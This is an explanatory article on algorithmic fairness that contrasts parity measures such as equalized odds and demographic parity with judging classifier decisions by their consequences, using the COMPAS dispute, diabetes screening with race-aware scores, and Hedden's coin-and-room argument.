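# Judging algorithmic fairness by its consequences: what decisions based on classifiers do to people, and what parity measures miss

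## Parity measures and the case for looking at outcomes

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research on whether people are treated fairly when statistical models guide decisions about them. Most of these models are classifiers, which use data about people to sort them into classes or estimate how likely an outcome is. Banks use classifiers to predict loan defaults, hospitals to pick patients for screening, courts to judge whether a defendant can safely be released before trial, and child protection agencies to estimate the risk of abuse. Researchers and auditors usually check the fairness of such systems with parity measures, which compare a statistic of the decisions or errors across groups, such as those defined by race or sex. A parity constraint requires the statistic to be equal across the groups.

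Sharad Goel of Harvard and his co-authors have proposed judging fairness instead by what the decisions do to people. This consequentialist approach began as a criticism of parity measures, and it is hard to follow without knowing how those measures work.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier usually gives each person a score, such as a 60 percent chance of a new arrest within two years, and a decision policy turns that score into an action. The most common policy is a threshold, where everyone above a certain score gets one decision and everyone below it gets the other. Lowering the threshold flags more of the people who would be arrested again, but also more of those who would not.

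Consider an invented court with two groups of 100 defendants each. Its tool gives every defendant a score of either 0.1 or 0.6, and the court labels everyone above 0.5 as high risk. Two years later the counts are these:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (score 0.6), new arrest | 36 | 12 |
| High risk (score 0.6), no new arrest | 24 | 8 |
| Low risk (score 0.1), new arrest | 4 | 8 |
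| Low risk (score 0.1), no new arrest | 36 | 72 |

The base rate, meaning how common the predicted outcome is, comes to 40 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. A decision is "positive" if the court applies the label, whether or not anyone wants it. The rates are 60 percent and 20 percent, so the court does not satisfy demographic parity.

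The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who get the positive decision. In group A that is 24 of 60, or 40 percent, and in group B it is 8 of 80, or 10 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who don't get the positive decision. In group A that is 4 of 40, or 10 percent, and in group B it is 8 of 20, or 40 percent. The true positive rate is 100 percent minus the false negative rate, which is 90 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B.

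*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduces two well-known criteria based on these rates. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well. The paper focuses on benefits like loans, where the positive outcome is repayment. Equal opportunity is appealing in that setting because it means that among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets the loan. The invented court fails both criteria. It could satisfy both by labelling all 200 defendants high risk, which suggests that passing such a test need not benefit anyone.

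Calibration concerns the score instead of the decision. It requires that, in every group, the outcome occur as often as the score implies among people with the same score. Among people the court's tool scored at 0.6, 36 of 60 in group A and 12 of 20 in group B were arrested again, which is 60 percent in each group. Among those scored at 0.1, 4 of 40 in group A and 8 of 80 in group B were arrested again, or 10 percent in each. The tool is therefore perfectly calibrated, although it fails every other criterion so far.

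Blinding means withholding protected traits such as race or sex from the model. Because it restricts only the inputs, a confusion table cannot show whether a model follows it. Hardt and colleagues thought blinding ineffective because other features often encode the trait, as a home address may encode race. They also criticized demographic parity, which lets a lender accept creditworthy applicants in one group and carelessly chosen ones in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction when outcome rates differ between groups. A court that predicted perfectly would label 40 people in group A and 20 in group B, violating demographic parity. Equalized odds always permits a perfect prediction.

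### The COMPAS dispute

The choice among these measures became a public dispute in 2016. *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the newsroom ProPublica (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), claimed that the risk tool COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The company Northpointe sold COMPAS to courts, where it scored defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. It did not use race as an input. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for over 7,000 people whom police had arrested there during 2013 and 2014. They then looked up which of these people faced new charges within two years.

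In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats every score above 4 as higher risk, 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend had such a score, a false positive rate of 44.85 percent. The rate for white defendants was 23.45 percent, or 349 of 1,488. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 47.72 percent, than for black defendants, at 27.99 percent.

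Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison and that what matters is predictive parity, which requires people labeled high-risk to reoffend at the same rate in each group. COMPAS roughly met that standard even in ProPublica's own tables, where 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants labeled high-risk reoffended.

Neither side had made an error of arithmetic that would dissolve the disagreement. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both findings could be true together. Write p for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of high-risk labels that turn out right. A group of n people contains pn(1 − FNR) true positives and (1 − p)n × FPR false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1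 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Putting the two together gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

In the invented court, PPV is 60 percent, so there are two wrong high-risk labels for every three correct ones. To lower group B's false negative rate to group A's 10 percent, the court must label as high-risk 18 of the 20 people in group B who will be arrested again. If PPV stays at 60 percent, there will also be 12 false positives among the other 80 people, a rate of 15 percent, compared with 40 percent in group A. To match that rate too, the court would need 32 false positives. Only 18 of its 50 high-risk labels in group B, or 36 percent, would then be correct, and a judge would have good reason to read the label differently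 for the two groups.

In the Broward data the base rates were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If the formula keeps the black defendants' PPV and false negative rate but uses the white base rate, their false positive rate falls from 45 percent to about 27. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported therefore follows from the difference in base rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that these base rates were wrong because of a mistake in how ProPublica had built its dataset, which raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake also made the PPVs of 63 and 59 percent too high, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which are central to ProPublica's charge.

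A second theorem, from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), concerns average scores and involves no threshold. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and people without the outcome also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

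To see why, let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y that of people with it. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). Groups with different base rates have different values of p/(1 − p), so they cannot share the same x and y unless x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. In the invented court, x is 0.30 for group A and 0.15 for group B, and y is 0.55 and 0.40. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a human judge's estimates as well as a program's.

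People disagree about how much these impossibility theorems matter for fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites Ben Green and Lily Hu, who argue that calling a clash of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorems show that any imperfect model will fail some parity test when base rates differ between groups, but they do not settle whether unequal error rates are wrong in themselves.

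### Parity in audits and bills

Auditors and legislators still adopted parity measures. American employment practice used one long before machine learning. Under guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies, a hiring procedure shows adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the group selected most often and the difference is statistically significant. This is the four-fifths rule, a loose form of demographic parity. In the invented court, if not being labeled high-risk counts as selection, the selection rates are 40 percent and 80 percent, and their ratio of one half is well below the four-fifths threshold.

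Whether selection rates pass the rule can depend on whether the data are pooled. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million job applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. The pooled selection rates passed the rule, but 10.62 percent of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants when each was tested separately.

The rule's legal status has become less certain. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's mid-2026 regulatory agenda included rescinding its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November and an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies could still apply their own versions.

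Idaho came close to requiring equal error rates by law in criminal justice. As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned pretrial risk algorithms until testing had shown them to be "free of bias", defined as predicting successfully at the same rate for protected classes and everyone else, with a balanced rate of error. The word "successfully" is ambiguous. If it refers to overall accuracy, a tool might conceivably comply. If it refers to how often a high-risk label proves right, and the balanced rate of error covers both kinds of error, the bill required a combination that Chouldechova had shown to be impossible when base rates differ.

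Opponents' more practical worry was that strict anti-bias rules would block the use of risk tools to release people who were in jail only because they could not pay bail. The sponsor, Greg Chaney, told MuckRock that he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones (*Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*). The committee's bill still changed, and the version that passed, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), has no parity requirement. It opens the data and documents behind a tool to public inspection and entitles defendants to see how their own scores were calculated. The governor signed it on 28 March 2019 (LegiScan, *ID H0118*, 2019).

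### Judging by outcomes

Every parity measure above uses only three facts about a person: group, decision or score, and recorded outcome. Hardt and colleagues called such criteria "oblivious" and proved that situations which seem to differ in fairness can produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can distinguish them. The three facts also omit what a decision does to the person who receives it.

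To describe what a decision does to a person, researchers borrow the idea of potential outcomes from the study of cause and effect. A person has one potential outcome for each possible decision. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of college admission. Let Y(1) be whether an applicant would earn a degree if this college admits her, and Y(0) whether she would earn one if it rejects her. She may well earn one even if rejected, since she can graduate elsewhere. The difference between Y(1) and Y(0) is the treatment effect, which can be zero even for an applicant with an excellent chance of graduating. A classifier that predicts graduation accurately may therefore be poor at identifying whom admission would help. The college never observes both outcomes for the same applicant, so estimating effects requires experiments or assumptions.

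The consequentialist alternative is to name the outcomes that matter, such as illnesses found early, crimes prevented, days in jail or the make-up of a student body, and to estimate how each feasible decision policy would affect them, for each group where that is of interest. The policy is then chosen according to openly stated preferences, including any about how benefits and burdens fall across groups. The chosen policy may have equal error rates, but this approach does not require them in advance.

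*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) is an early and simple example of judging pretrial detention policies by their outcomes. Let Y be 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released and 0 otherwise, and let d be 1 if the court detains the defendant and 0 otherwise. Let c be the cost of one detention, in units of crimes prevented. The utility of a policy, which measures how good its results are, is the average of Yd − cd over all defendants. If p is the probability that a given defendant would commit a violent crime if released, this equals the average of d(p − c), so detaining a defendant raises utility exactly when p exceeds c. Without a parity constraint, the best policy is therefore a single threshold at c for everyone. The paper proves that the best policy under demographic parity, or under equal false positive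 rates, generally needs a different threshold for each group.

Suppose the invented court detains everyone it labels high risk, the arrests in the table are crimes that would follow release, and c is 0.5. Detaining the 80 defendants with a score of 0.6 prevents 48 crimes, and subtracting c for each detention gives a utility of 48 − 40 = 8. To satisfy demographic parity with the same number of detentions, the court must detain 40 people in each group. It therefore releases 20 people in group A whose risk is 60 percent and detains 20 in group B whose risk is 10 percent. This prevents only 38 crimes, so the utility falls to 38 − 40 = −2, which is worse than the utility of 0 from detaining nobody.

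This result depends on what the utility includes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call theirs "immediate" because it omits a policy's long-term and systemic effects, and it gives all violent crimes the same weight and all detentions the same weight. Someone who believes that jailing 60 of every 100 people in one group does damage of its own can add a term for that damage, and a different policy may then have the highest utility. The moral disagreement remains, but people must express it as preferences and can see the crimes and detentions that each preference would entail. That is arguably more useful to a legislature than a ratio of error rates. However, this approach also requires estimates of what would happen under policies that nobody has tried, which a parity audit does not need.

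Goel and his collaborators developed the approach between 2017 and 2024, first at Stanford and later largely at Harvard. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* draws much of its material from a 2018 paper by Sam Corbett-Davies and Goel and a 2022 paper led by Hamed Nilforoshan. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) presents the case to practitioners and criticizes three constraints: blinding, equal decision rates and equal error rates.

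Stating preferences is much easier for some decisions than for others. A college has a fixed number of places, so admitting one applicant means turning away another, and people disagree about what the class should look like. A health system could in principle screen every adult for diabetes, and testing one patient doesn't prevent another from being tested, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues add up what screening is worth to each patient.

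## Diabetes screening: when equal rates make every group worse off

About one in ten Americans has type 2 diabetes, which can lead to heart disease, kidney disease and loss of vision. People who learn of it early can often avoid the worst complications through medication, diet and exercise. A blood test detects the disease, but doctors recommend it only to people whose risk is high enough to justify the time and expense.

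### The threshold rule

How high is high enough depends on two quantities. Let B be the benefit of finding a case of diabetes and c the cost of a test, including the inconvenience. Screening gives a patient with diabetes B − c and costs a patient without it c. If r is the patient's risk of having the disease, the expected value of the test is

r(B − c) − (1 − r)c = rB − c,

which is positive exactly when r is greater than c/B. If finding a case is worth 50 tests, for example, it pays to screen anyone whose risk is above 2 percent. An analysis that Rahul Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2022 puts the threshold at 1.5 percent, which implies that finding a case is worth about 67 tests.

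The rule has the same form as the one for detaining defendants, but detention harms the defendant and benefits other people, whereas a patient bears the burden of the test and also gets the benefit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that, because tests are not scarce and diabetes is not contagious, a health system that makes the best decision for each patient also achieves the highest total benefit, using one threshold for everyone. This would not hold for an infectious disease, since a test would also protect other people.

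The rule assumes that B and c are the same for all patients. If early treatment helped younger patients more, their threshold should be lower because they would benefit more from testing, not because some rate should be equal.

### What blinding costs

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues applied the 1.5 percent threshold to the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. Their data cover about 18,000 people from 2011 to 2018 who were aged 18 to 70, were not pregnant, and had a body mass index (BMI) between 18.5 and 50. Because the survey includes a blood test, the data also include diabetes cases that no doctor had diagnosed. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses would miss these cases.

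The researchers estimated each person's risk of diabetes in two ways, once from age and BMI alone and once from age, BMI, and race or ethnicity. Under the first, race-blind model, people with the same score had different actual risks depending on their group. Among people it scored at 1 percent, about 0.5 percent of White patients and about 1.6 percent of Asian patients had diabetes. It also underestimated the risk of Black and Hispanic patients. The race-aware model made no such systematic errors.

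Two hypothetical patients show how this affects decisions. The first is a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5. The blind model estimates a risk of 1.15 percent, so this patient gets no test, although close to 2 percent of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. If finding a case is worth 67 tests, the expected value of screening is 0.02 × 67 − 1, so the patient loses a benefit worth about a third of a test. The second is a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5. The blind model estimates a risk of 1.9 percent and recommends a test, but only 1.3 percent of such patients have diabetes. The expected value of screening is then 0.013 × 67 − 1, a loss of about an eighth of a test. The race-aware model correctly recommends testing the first patient and not the second.

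Across the whole sample, blinding would leave nearly 14 percent of Asian patients without a test they could expect to benefit from, and would give about 9 percent of White patients a test whose expected burdens outweigh its benefits. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who used a slightly smaller NHANES sample, calculated that a threshold of 1.5 percent on blind scores works like a threshold of about 1 percent for White patients and 3 percent for Asian patients, so a rule that ignores race holds the two groups to different standards. The researchers also proved that no blind policy can be the best one if the protected trait adds information to the prediction and some patients have risks near the threshold.

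Other information does not seem to replace race well in predicting diabetes risk. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, added ten variables to a race-blind model, including waist circumference, income and whether close relatives had diabetes, and the model still misjudged risk by race. Results for lung function are more mixed. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) reports that in NHANES data, adding race to a model that included height reduced the average error for Black people by 29.5 percent. Once the model also included sitting height and waist circumference, adding race reduced the error by only 0.9 percent. With the same measurements included, adding race still reduced the error by 40.3 percent in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. How much accuracy a model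 loses by leaving out race therefore depends on its other variables and on the population it is used for.

Ignoring sex causes the same problem in the courts. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about 55 percent of the time and men with the same score about 65 percent, because the score does not account for women reoffending less often than men with similar records. A judge who treats men and women with the same score alike is therefore stricter with women than with men of equal risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues noted in 2018 that some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, had adopted separate tools for men and women for this reason.

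### Why one threshold produces unequal rates

Suppose the health system uses the race-aware scores and screens everyone who scores above 1.5 percent. According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, it then tests 93 percent of Asian patients, 90 percent of Hispanic patients, 88 percent of Black patients and 76 percent of White patients, so it fails demographic parity. It also fails equal opportunity, because the false negative rate (the share of people with diabetes who get no test) is 1.7 percent for White patients and less than 0.1 percent for Asian patients.

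These gaps do not show that anyone received a bad decision. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people in which everyone has a diabetes risk of either 1 percent or 8 percent. In the first group 900 people have the higher risk, and in the second 700 do. Screening everyone above a 1.5 percent threshold covers 90 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second. It misses 1 of the 73 cases of diabetes in the first group (1.4 percent) and 3 of the 59 cases in the second (5.1 percent). Yet all 2,000 people got the best decision for them, given their known risk.

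Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A marginal patient is one whose risk is right at the threshold. Comparing the marginal patients in two groups would show whether a health system applies the same standard to both. Screening rates and error rates average over everyone, including the many people far from the threshold, so they mostly reflect how risk is distributed within each group. Researchers encountered the problem long before machine learning, when they tried to detect discrimination in human decisions.

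When groups have different base rates, their distributions of risk must also differ, because the average of calibrated scores in a group equals its base rate. In the sample that Corbett-Davies and colleagues used, 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of White Americans had diabetes, so no choice of variables could have given the two groups the same distribution of risk. The researchers prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, no policy that maximizes utility satisfies demographic parity or has equal false positive rates. "Almost every" means roughly that distributions picked at random would have zero chance of being an exception.

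### Making the rates equal

A health system could still require equal screening rates. The single threshold of 1.5 percent risk screens about 85 percent of all patients, so the system could test the riskiest 85 percent of each group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that this lowers the threshold for White patients to about 1 percent and raises it for Asian patients to about 2.5 percent. White patients with a risk between 1 and 1.5 percent then get a test whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits for them, while Asian patients with a risk between 1.5 and 2.5 percent miss a test that would be worthwhile. Some Hispanic and Black patients also miss a worthwhile test, because 90 percent of Hispanic patients and 88 percent of Black patients were above the original threshold and only 85 percent of each group now get tested.

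Every changed decision leaves the person concerned worse off. Nobody else gains, because tests are not scarce here and withholding one from a patient does not free it for another who needs it. All four groups include people whose decisions changed, so each group is worse off on average.

To make false negative rates equal instead, the system could screen White patients whose risk of diabetes is above 0.9 percent and Asian patients whose risk is above 2.5 percent. Both groups would then have a false negative rate of 0.7 percent. The system would miss fewer cases among White patients, but only by testing many people whose risk is too low to justify the test. Among Asian patients, the rate would rise from less than 0.1 percent to 0.7 percent, so the system would make the rates equal partly by missing more cases in this group.

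The false negative rates suggest that the single threshold misses too many White patients with diabetes, while the false positive rates suggest that it tests too many Asian patients. In the smaller sample, it screened 79 percent of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67 percent of White Americans without it. Equalizing the false positive rates would again require different thresholds for the two groups.

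Blinding, equal screening rates and equal false negative rates rest on different ideas of fairness, but here they have nearly the same effect. Each lowers the diabetes risk at which White patients are screened to around 1 percent and raises it for Asian patients to between 2.5 and 3 percent. Separate thresholds by race require the clinic to know each patient's race, so they don't address objections to using race in medicine. Testing everyone would satisfy both equal-rate rules without using race, but it would make low-risk patients in every group worse off.

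### When the best candidates lose out

In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe defended its tool by a different standard, predictive parity. In screening, this would require the test to find diabetes in the same share of screened patients in each group. The best policy under this standard can be stranger than any of those above, even though the standard seems closer to treating equal risks equally. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) worked out that policy in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*.

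Requiring equal decision rates or equal error rates leads to a separate minimum score for each group, but the people with the highest scores in each group still come first. Predictive parity can reverse that order. If a bank approves every loan applicant in a group, the share of loans repaid equals the group's base rate, and setting a minimum score raises that share. To push the share below the base rate, the bank has to turn down some of its highest-scoring applicants. To approve as many people as possible at that lower share, it has to start with the lowest-scoring applicant and work upward until the share rises to the target, which produces a maximum score instead of a minimum.

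A bank would aim for a lower repayment share in one group only to match the share in the other. In one of Baumann and colleagues' simulations, the bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so without a constraint it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 30 percent. The base rate is 39 percent in a large group and 60 percent in a group one tenth the size. With the 30 percent threshold, borrowers repay 51 percent of loans in the large group and 63 percent in the small one. The constraint requires these shares to be equal, and with strict standards for the large group the bank would lose many profitable loans. Its most profitable option is a repayment share of 56 percent in both groups. Since that is below the small group's base rate, the bank refuses everyone in the small group whose chance of repaying is above 84 percent and lends to everyone else in that group,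 including people who are almost certain to default.

When the two groups are the same size, the best policy is less strange but hardly fairer. The bank requires applicants from the group with the lower base rate to have a 44 percent chance of repaying, but requires only 8 percent from applicants in the other group.

Baumann and colleagues also fitted a model to ProPublica's data from Broward County. In one scenario, releasing someone who reoffends is treated as ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not. Without a constraint, the best threshold for detention is a 15 percent risk of reoffending for everyone. Under predictive parity, it becomes 5 percent for non-white defendants and 27 percent for white defendants. They add that if the non-white group were much smaller, the best policy under that constraint would release the group's highest-risk members.

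No judge would knowingly do this, and a human would probably step in before a bank or a hospital did. But checking for predictive parity would not reveal the problem, because the policy satisfies it perfectly. Nor does it help to also require that the people who do not get the positive decision have the outcome equally often in each group. In every group but one, the best policy under both conditions passes over some people in favor of others with lower scores.

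### The case for leaving race out

The strongest reasons for race-blind medicine concern how patients and doctors respond to the use of race, and have little to do with rates. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who favor judging screening by its results, concede that race-aware scores could strengthen the belief that racial groups differ by nature, and that many minority patients already distrust the health system. Race is partly a social category, and the differences in diabetes risk probably have both environmental and genetic causes, but a patient who sees a box for race on a medical form may conclude that the differences are simply innate. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor who supports new race-neutral guidelines on heart disease describes dreading the software prompt "Black, White, or other?" because answering it meant guessing or asking an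 awkward question.

Medicine has been moving away from using race in clinical estimates for several years. Many hospitals have stopped adjusting estimates of kidney function for race, partly out of concern that the adjustment could put Black patients lower on the transplant list. The American Heart Association has released equations for heart risk that do not use race.

The economist Charles Manski and his colleagues have disputed the reasoning behind this movement. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains their view that a variable is useful for prediction if it is statistically associated with the disease, so race can be useful even if it is a social category and nobody has shown that it causes the illness. They are right about prediction, but their argument does not address the worry about how race-aware scores affect people's beliefs and trust. Anyone who judges policies by their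 outcomes has to count those effects too, and ask how much health patients would give up to avoid them.

Coots, Goel and colleagues estimated how much patients benefit when a diabetes risk model takes race into account, and the gain was surprisingly small. They assumed that finding a case is worth the cost of 70 tests. The race-aware model then improved the average person's outcome by 0.015 of the cost of a test, or $1.50 if a test costs $100. The gain was nearly $8 for Asian patients, $1.60 for White patients, and about five cents or less for Hispanic and Black patients. Ignoring race therefore makes all four groups worse off, but two of them only very slightly.

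Such badly calibrated scores do so little damage for two reasons. First, most people are far enough from the threshold that both models lead to the same recommendation for them. This is true of 84 percent of Asian patients, 93 percent of White patients, 96 percent of Hispanic patients and 97 percent of Black patients. Second, the rest are close to the threshold, where by definition the benefits of a test equal its drawbacks. A wrong decision exactly at the threshold does no harm, and the harm grows only gradually with distance from it. If the errors in the scores are small, halving them halves both the number of wrong decisions and the average harm of each, so the total harm falls to about a quarter.

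The finding holds for other diseases. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, looked at statins for heart disease, preventive drugs for breast cancer and scans for lung cancer. They counted each sick person correctly treated or screened as one unit of benefit, before subtracting costs. The table compares the benefit of adding race to the model with the benefit of using the race-blind model instead of doing nothing.

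| | Same decision from both models | Benefit of the race-blind model, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial or ethnic group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases. In the same units, the diabetes result is about 2 overall and 11 for Asian patients.

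These estimates of the value of using race could be too high or too low. The 2025 study assumed that the existing race-aware models were accurate, and it produced the blind scores by averaging over race. A blind model built from scratch with other useful variables might do better, in which case including race would help even less. If early detection benefits some groups more than others, including race would help more. If a group's recorded risk is wrong because of how doctors diagnose its members, a model that uses race could make the error worse.

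Using race in risk scores matters much more when treatment is scarce. If there is not enough for everyone who would benefit, the threshold depends on supply, and people near it are no longer indifferent to whether they are treated. If only the riskiest quarter of patients could have statins, using race would add about 80 per 10,000 to the 533 per 10,000 that Black patients gain from the race-blind model. For diabetes, Coots and colleagues (2023) found that if a budget covered only the riskiest half of Americans, race-aware scores would benefit minority patients about ten times as much as they would without that limit.

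So where tests are plentiful, a health system that leaves race out to protect its patients' trust gives up little, and Coots and colleagues accept that this may be worthwhile. Equal screening rates are harder to defend. Equalizing them shifts the thresholds about as far as leaving race out does, so the loss per person is probably also small, but it is hard to say what patients gain. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues reach a similar view of equal error rates in this case.

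### When comparing error rates is useful

Error rates are still useful to an auditor. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study of speech recognition in which leading systems made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers, probably because the training data included too little speech from Black people. They also cite an audit of commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph, which found that the programs were less accurate for people with darker skin and least accurate for darker-skinned women.

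The gaps are informative in these cases because there is no reason to expect the task to be much harder for one group. The recording contains the words, and a system with enough suitable training data should be able to recover them whoever is speaking. By contrast, a person's age and BMI are not enough to determine whether that person has diabetes. Even a model that makes the best possible use of them will have unequal error rates if the groups differ in risk.

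Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) generalize this point in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Even with unlimited and representative data, the best possible model usually performs unequally across groups. They suggest a comparison to find out where a gap comes from. Suppose one group is older and heavier than the population as a whole, and the model makes more errors for it. The auditor can reweight the population to match the group's ages and body weights, then compare again. If the gap disappears, the mix of patients accounts for it. If it remains, age and weight may relate to diabetes differently in that group.

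In US census data, this kind of reweighting by people's characteristics explained more of the racial gaps in predicting who earned over $50,000 than in predicting who had public health insurance. For insurance, adding race to the model also improved the predictions for nearly every group. But if a crude model is equally bad for similar people in every group, reweighting makes the gap disappear even though better data or a better model would have helped. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using reweighting alongside the usual comparison of error rates.

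For risk scores, calibration within each group is a more direct check, and the researchers used it to discover the problem with the blind diabetes model. But it can miss deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighborhood and ignores their income and credit history. If applicants of different races default equally often within each neighborhood, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas, so an auditor also needs to know what information the bank had and chose not to use.

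## Coins and rooms: whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves

Equalizing error rates in diabetes screening would harm patients in every group, but unequal rates might still be unfair. People often accept drawbacks for the sake of fairness. Jury trials are slow and expensive, for instance, but few people would abolish them for that reason. If unequal error rates wrong someone, a health system has some reason to equalize them even if patients' health suffers. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that unequal error rates wrong nobody, using an example in which a perfectly fair prediction fails almost every parity measure.

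### People with coins

In the example, everyone receives a biased coin at random, with a label that gives its exact chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads when tossed once. The best method ignores the room, uses the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

Suppose each room holds 20 people and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

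| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 | 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 |
| How their coins land | 9 heads, 3 tails | 6 heads, 4 tails |
| Predicted tails | 8 people with coins labeled 0.125 | 10 people with coins labeled 0.4 |
| How their coins land | 1 heads, 7 tails | 4 heads, 6 tails |

The false positive rate is 3 of 10 in room A and 4 of 10 in room B. The false negative rate is 1 of 10 in room A and 4 of 10 in room B. The method therefore violates equal opportunity and equalized odds. It also violates demographic parity, because it predicts heads for 60 percent of room A and 50 percent of room B. It violates predictive parity because 75 percent of its heads predictions are right in room A and 60 percent in room B. In total, the method violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden considers from the research literature.

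The error rates differ because most coins in room A have a probability of heads far from 0.5, which makes them easy to predict, while all the coins in room B are close to 0.5. Different base rates cannot explain the gap, since ten coins land heads in each room. The same problem, infra-marginality, also distorted the comparison of diabetes patients.

Nobody in either room seems to have a complaint. A person in room B whose coin had a label of 0.6 and landed tails was unlucky, but would have received the same prediction in room A. Adding stakes doesn't change this. Suppose everyone with a prediction of heads has to pay $10. The people in room A then pay $120 in total, and those in room B pay $100. If only the people with a wrong prediction of heads have to pay, the totals are $30 in room A and $40 in room B. Which room is worse off depends on the consequences attached to the predictions, but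 nobody pays because of the room they are in.

One fair method with unequal error rates is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal ones. Hedden also holds that unequal rates are not even a small unfairness that other considerations outweigh, because nothing about the coin method is unfair. The argument is about predictions, and about unfairness to individuals because of their group. A court could still use a fair prediction unfairly, and unequal error rates could still be a sign that something else has gone wrong.

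The argument also works without coins. If any calibrated algorithm, such as one that predicts reoffending, scores a group of people and we randomly split them between two rooms, the error rates may differ between the rooms, depending on who ends up in each. How people came to have the traits that the algorithm uses may be unjust, but the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly for being in one room or the other.

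### Whether fairness requires calibration

Calibration is the only criterion not ruled out. A score of 0.75 means a 75 percent chance of heads in either room, however people are distributed between them. Hedden also argues for requiring calibration because, if the same score meant different chances in the two rooms, anyone using the scores would have to read them differently depending on the room. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that such a difference gives a decision-maker who can see people's groups an incentive to treat people with the same score differently.

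Calibration can conflict with blinding, as it did for the diabetes scores. If the coins had no labels, and people knew only that coins in room A land heads 10 percent of the time and coins in room B 30 percent, a calibrated score would have to depend on the room. Hedden would then rather give up blinding than calibration.

Some philosophers deny that fairness requires calibration, and one example that fails to refute the requirement does not prove them wrong. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, rejects the common defence that calibration makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. In the invented court, 36 of the 60 people in group A with a score of 0.6 were arrested again. Suppose that 30 of the 60 had jobs, and that 10 of those 30 were arrested again, compared with 26 of the 30 without jobs. The score would be calibrated by group but badly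 miscalibrated by employment. Hu argues that only a perfectly accurate algorithm could be calibrated for every group to which people belong.

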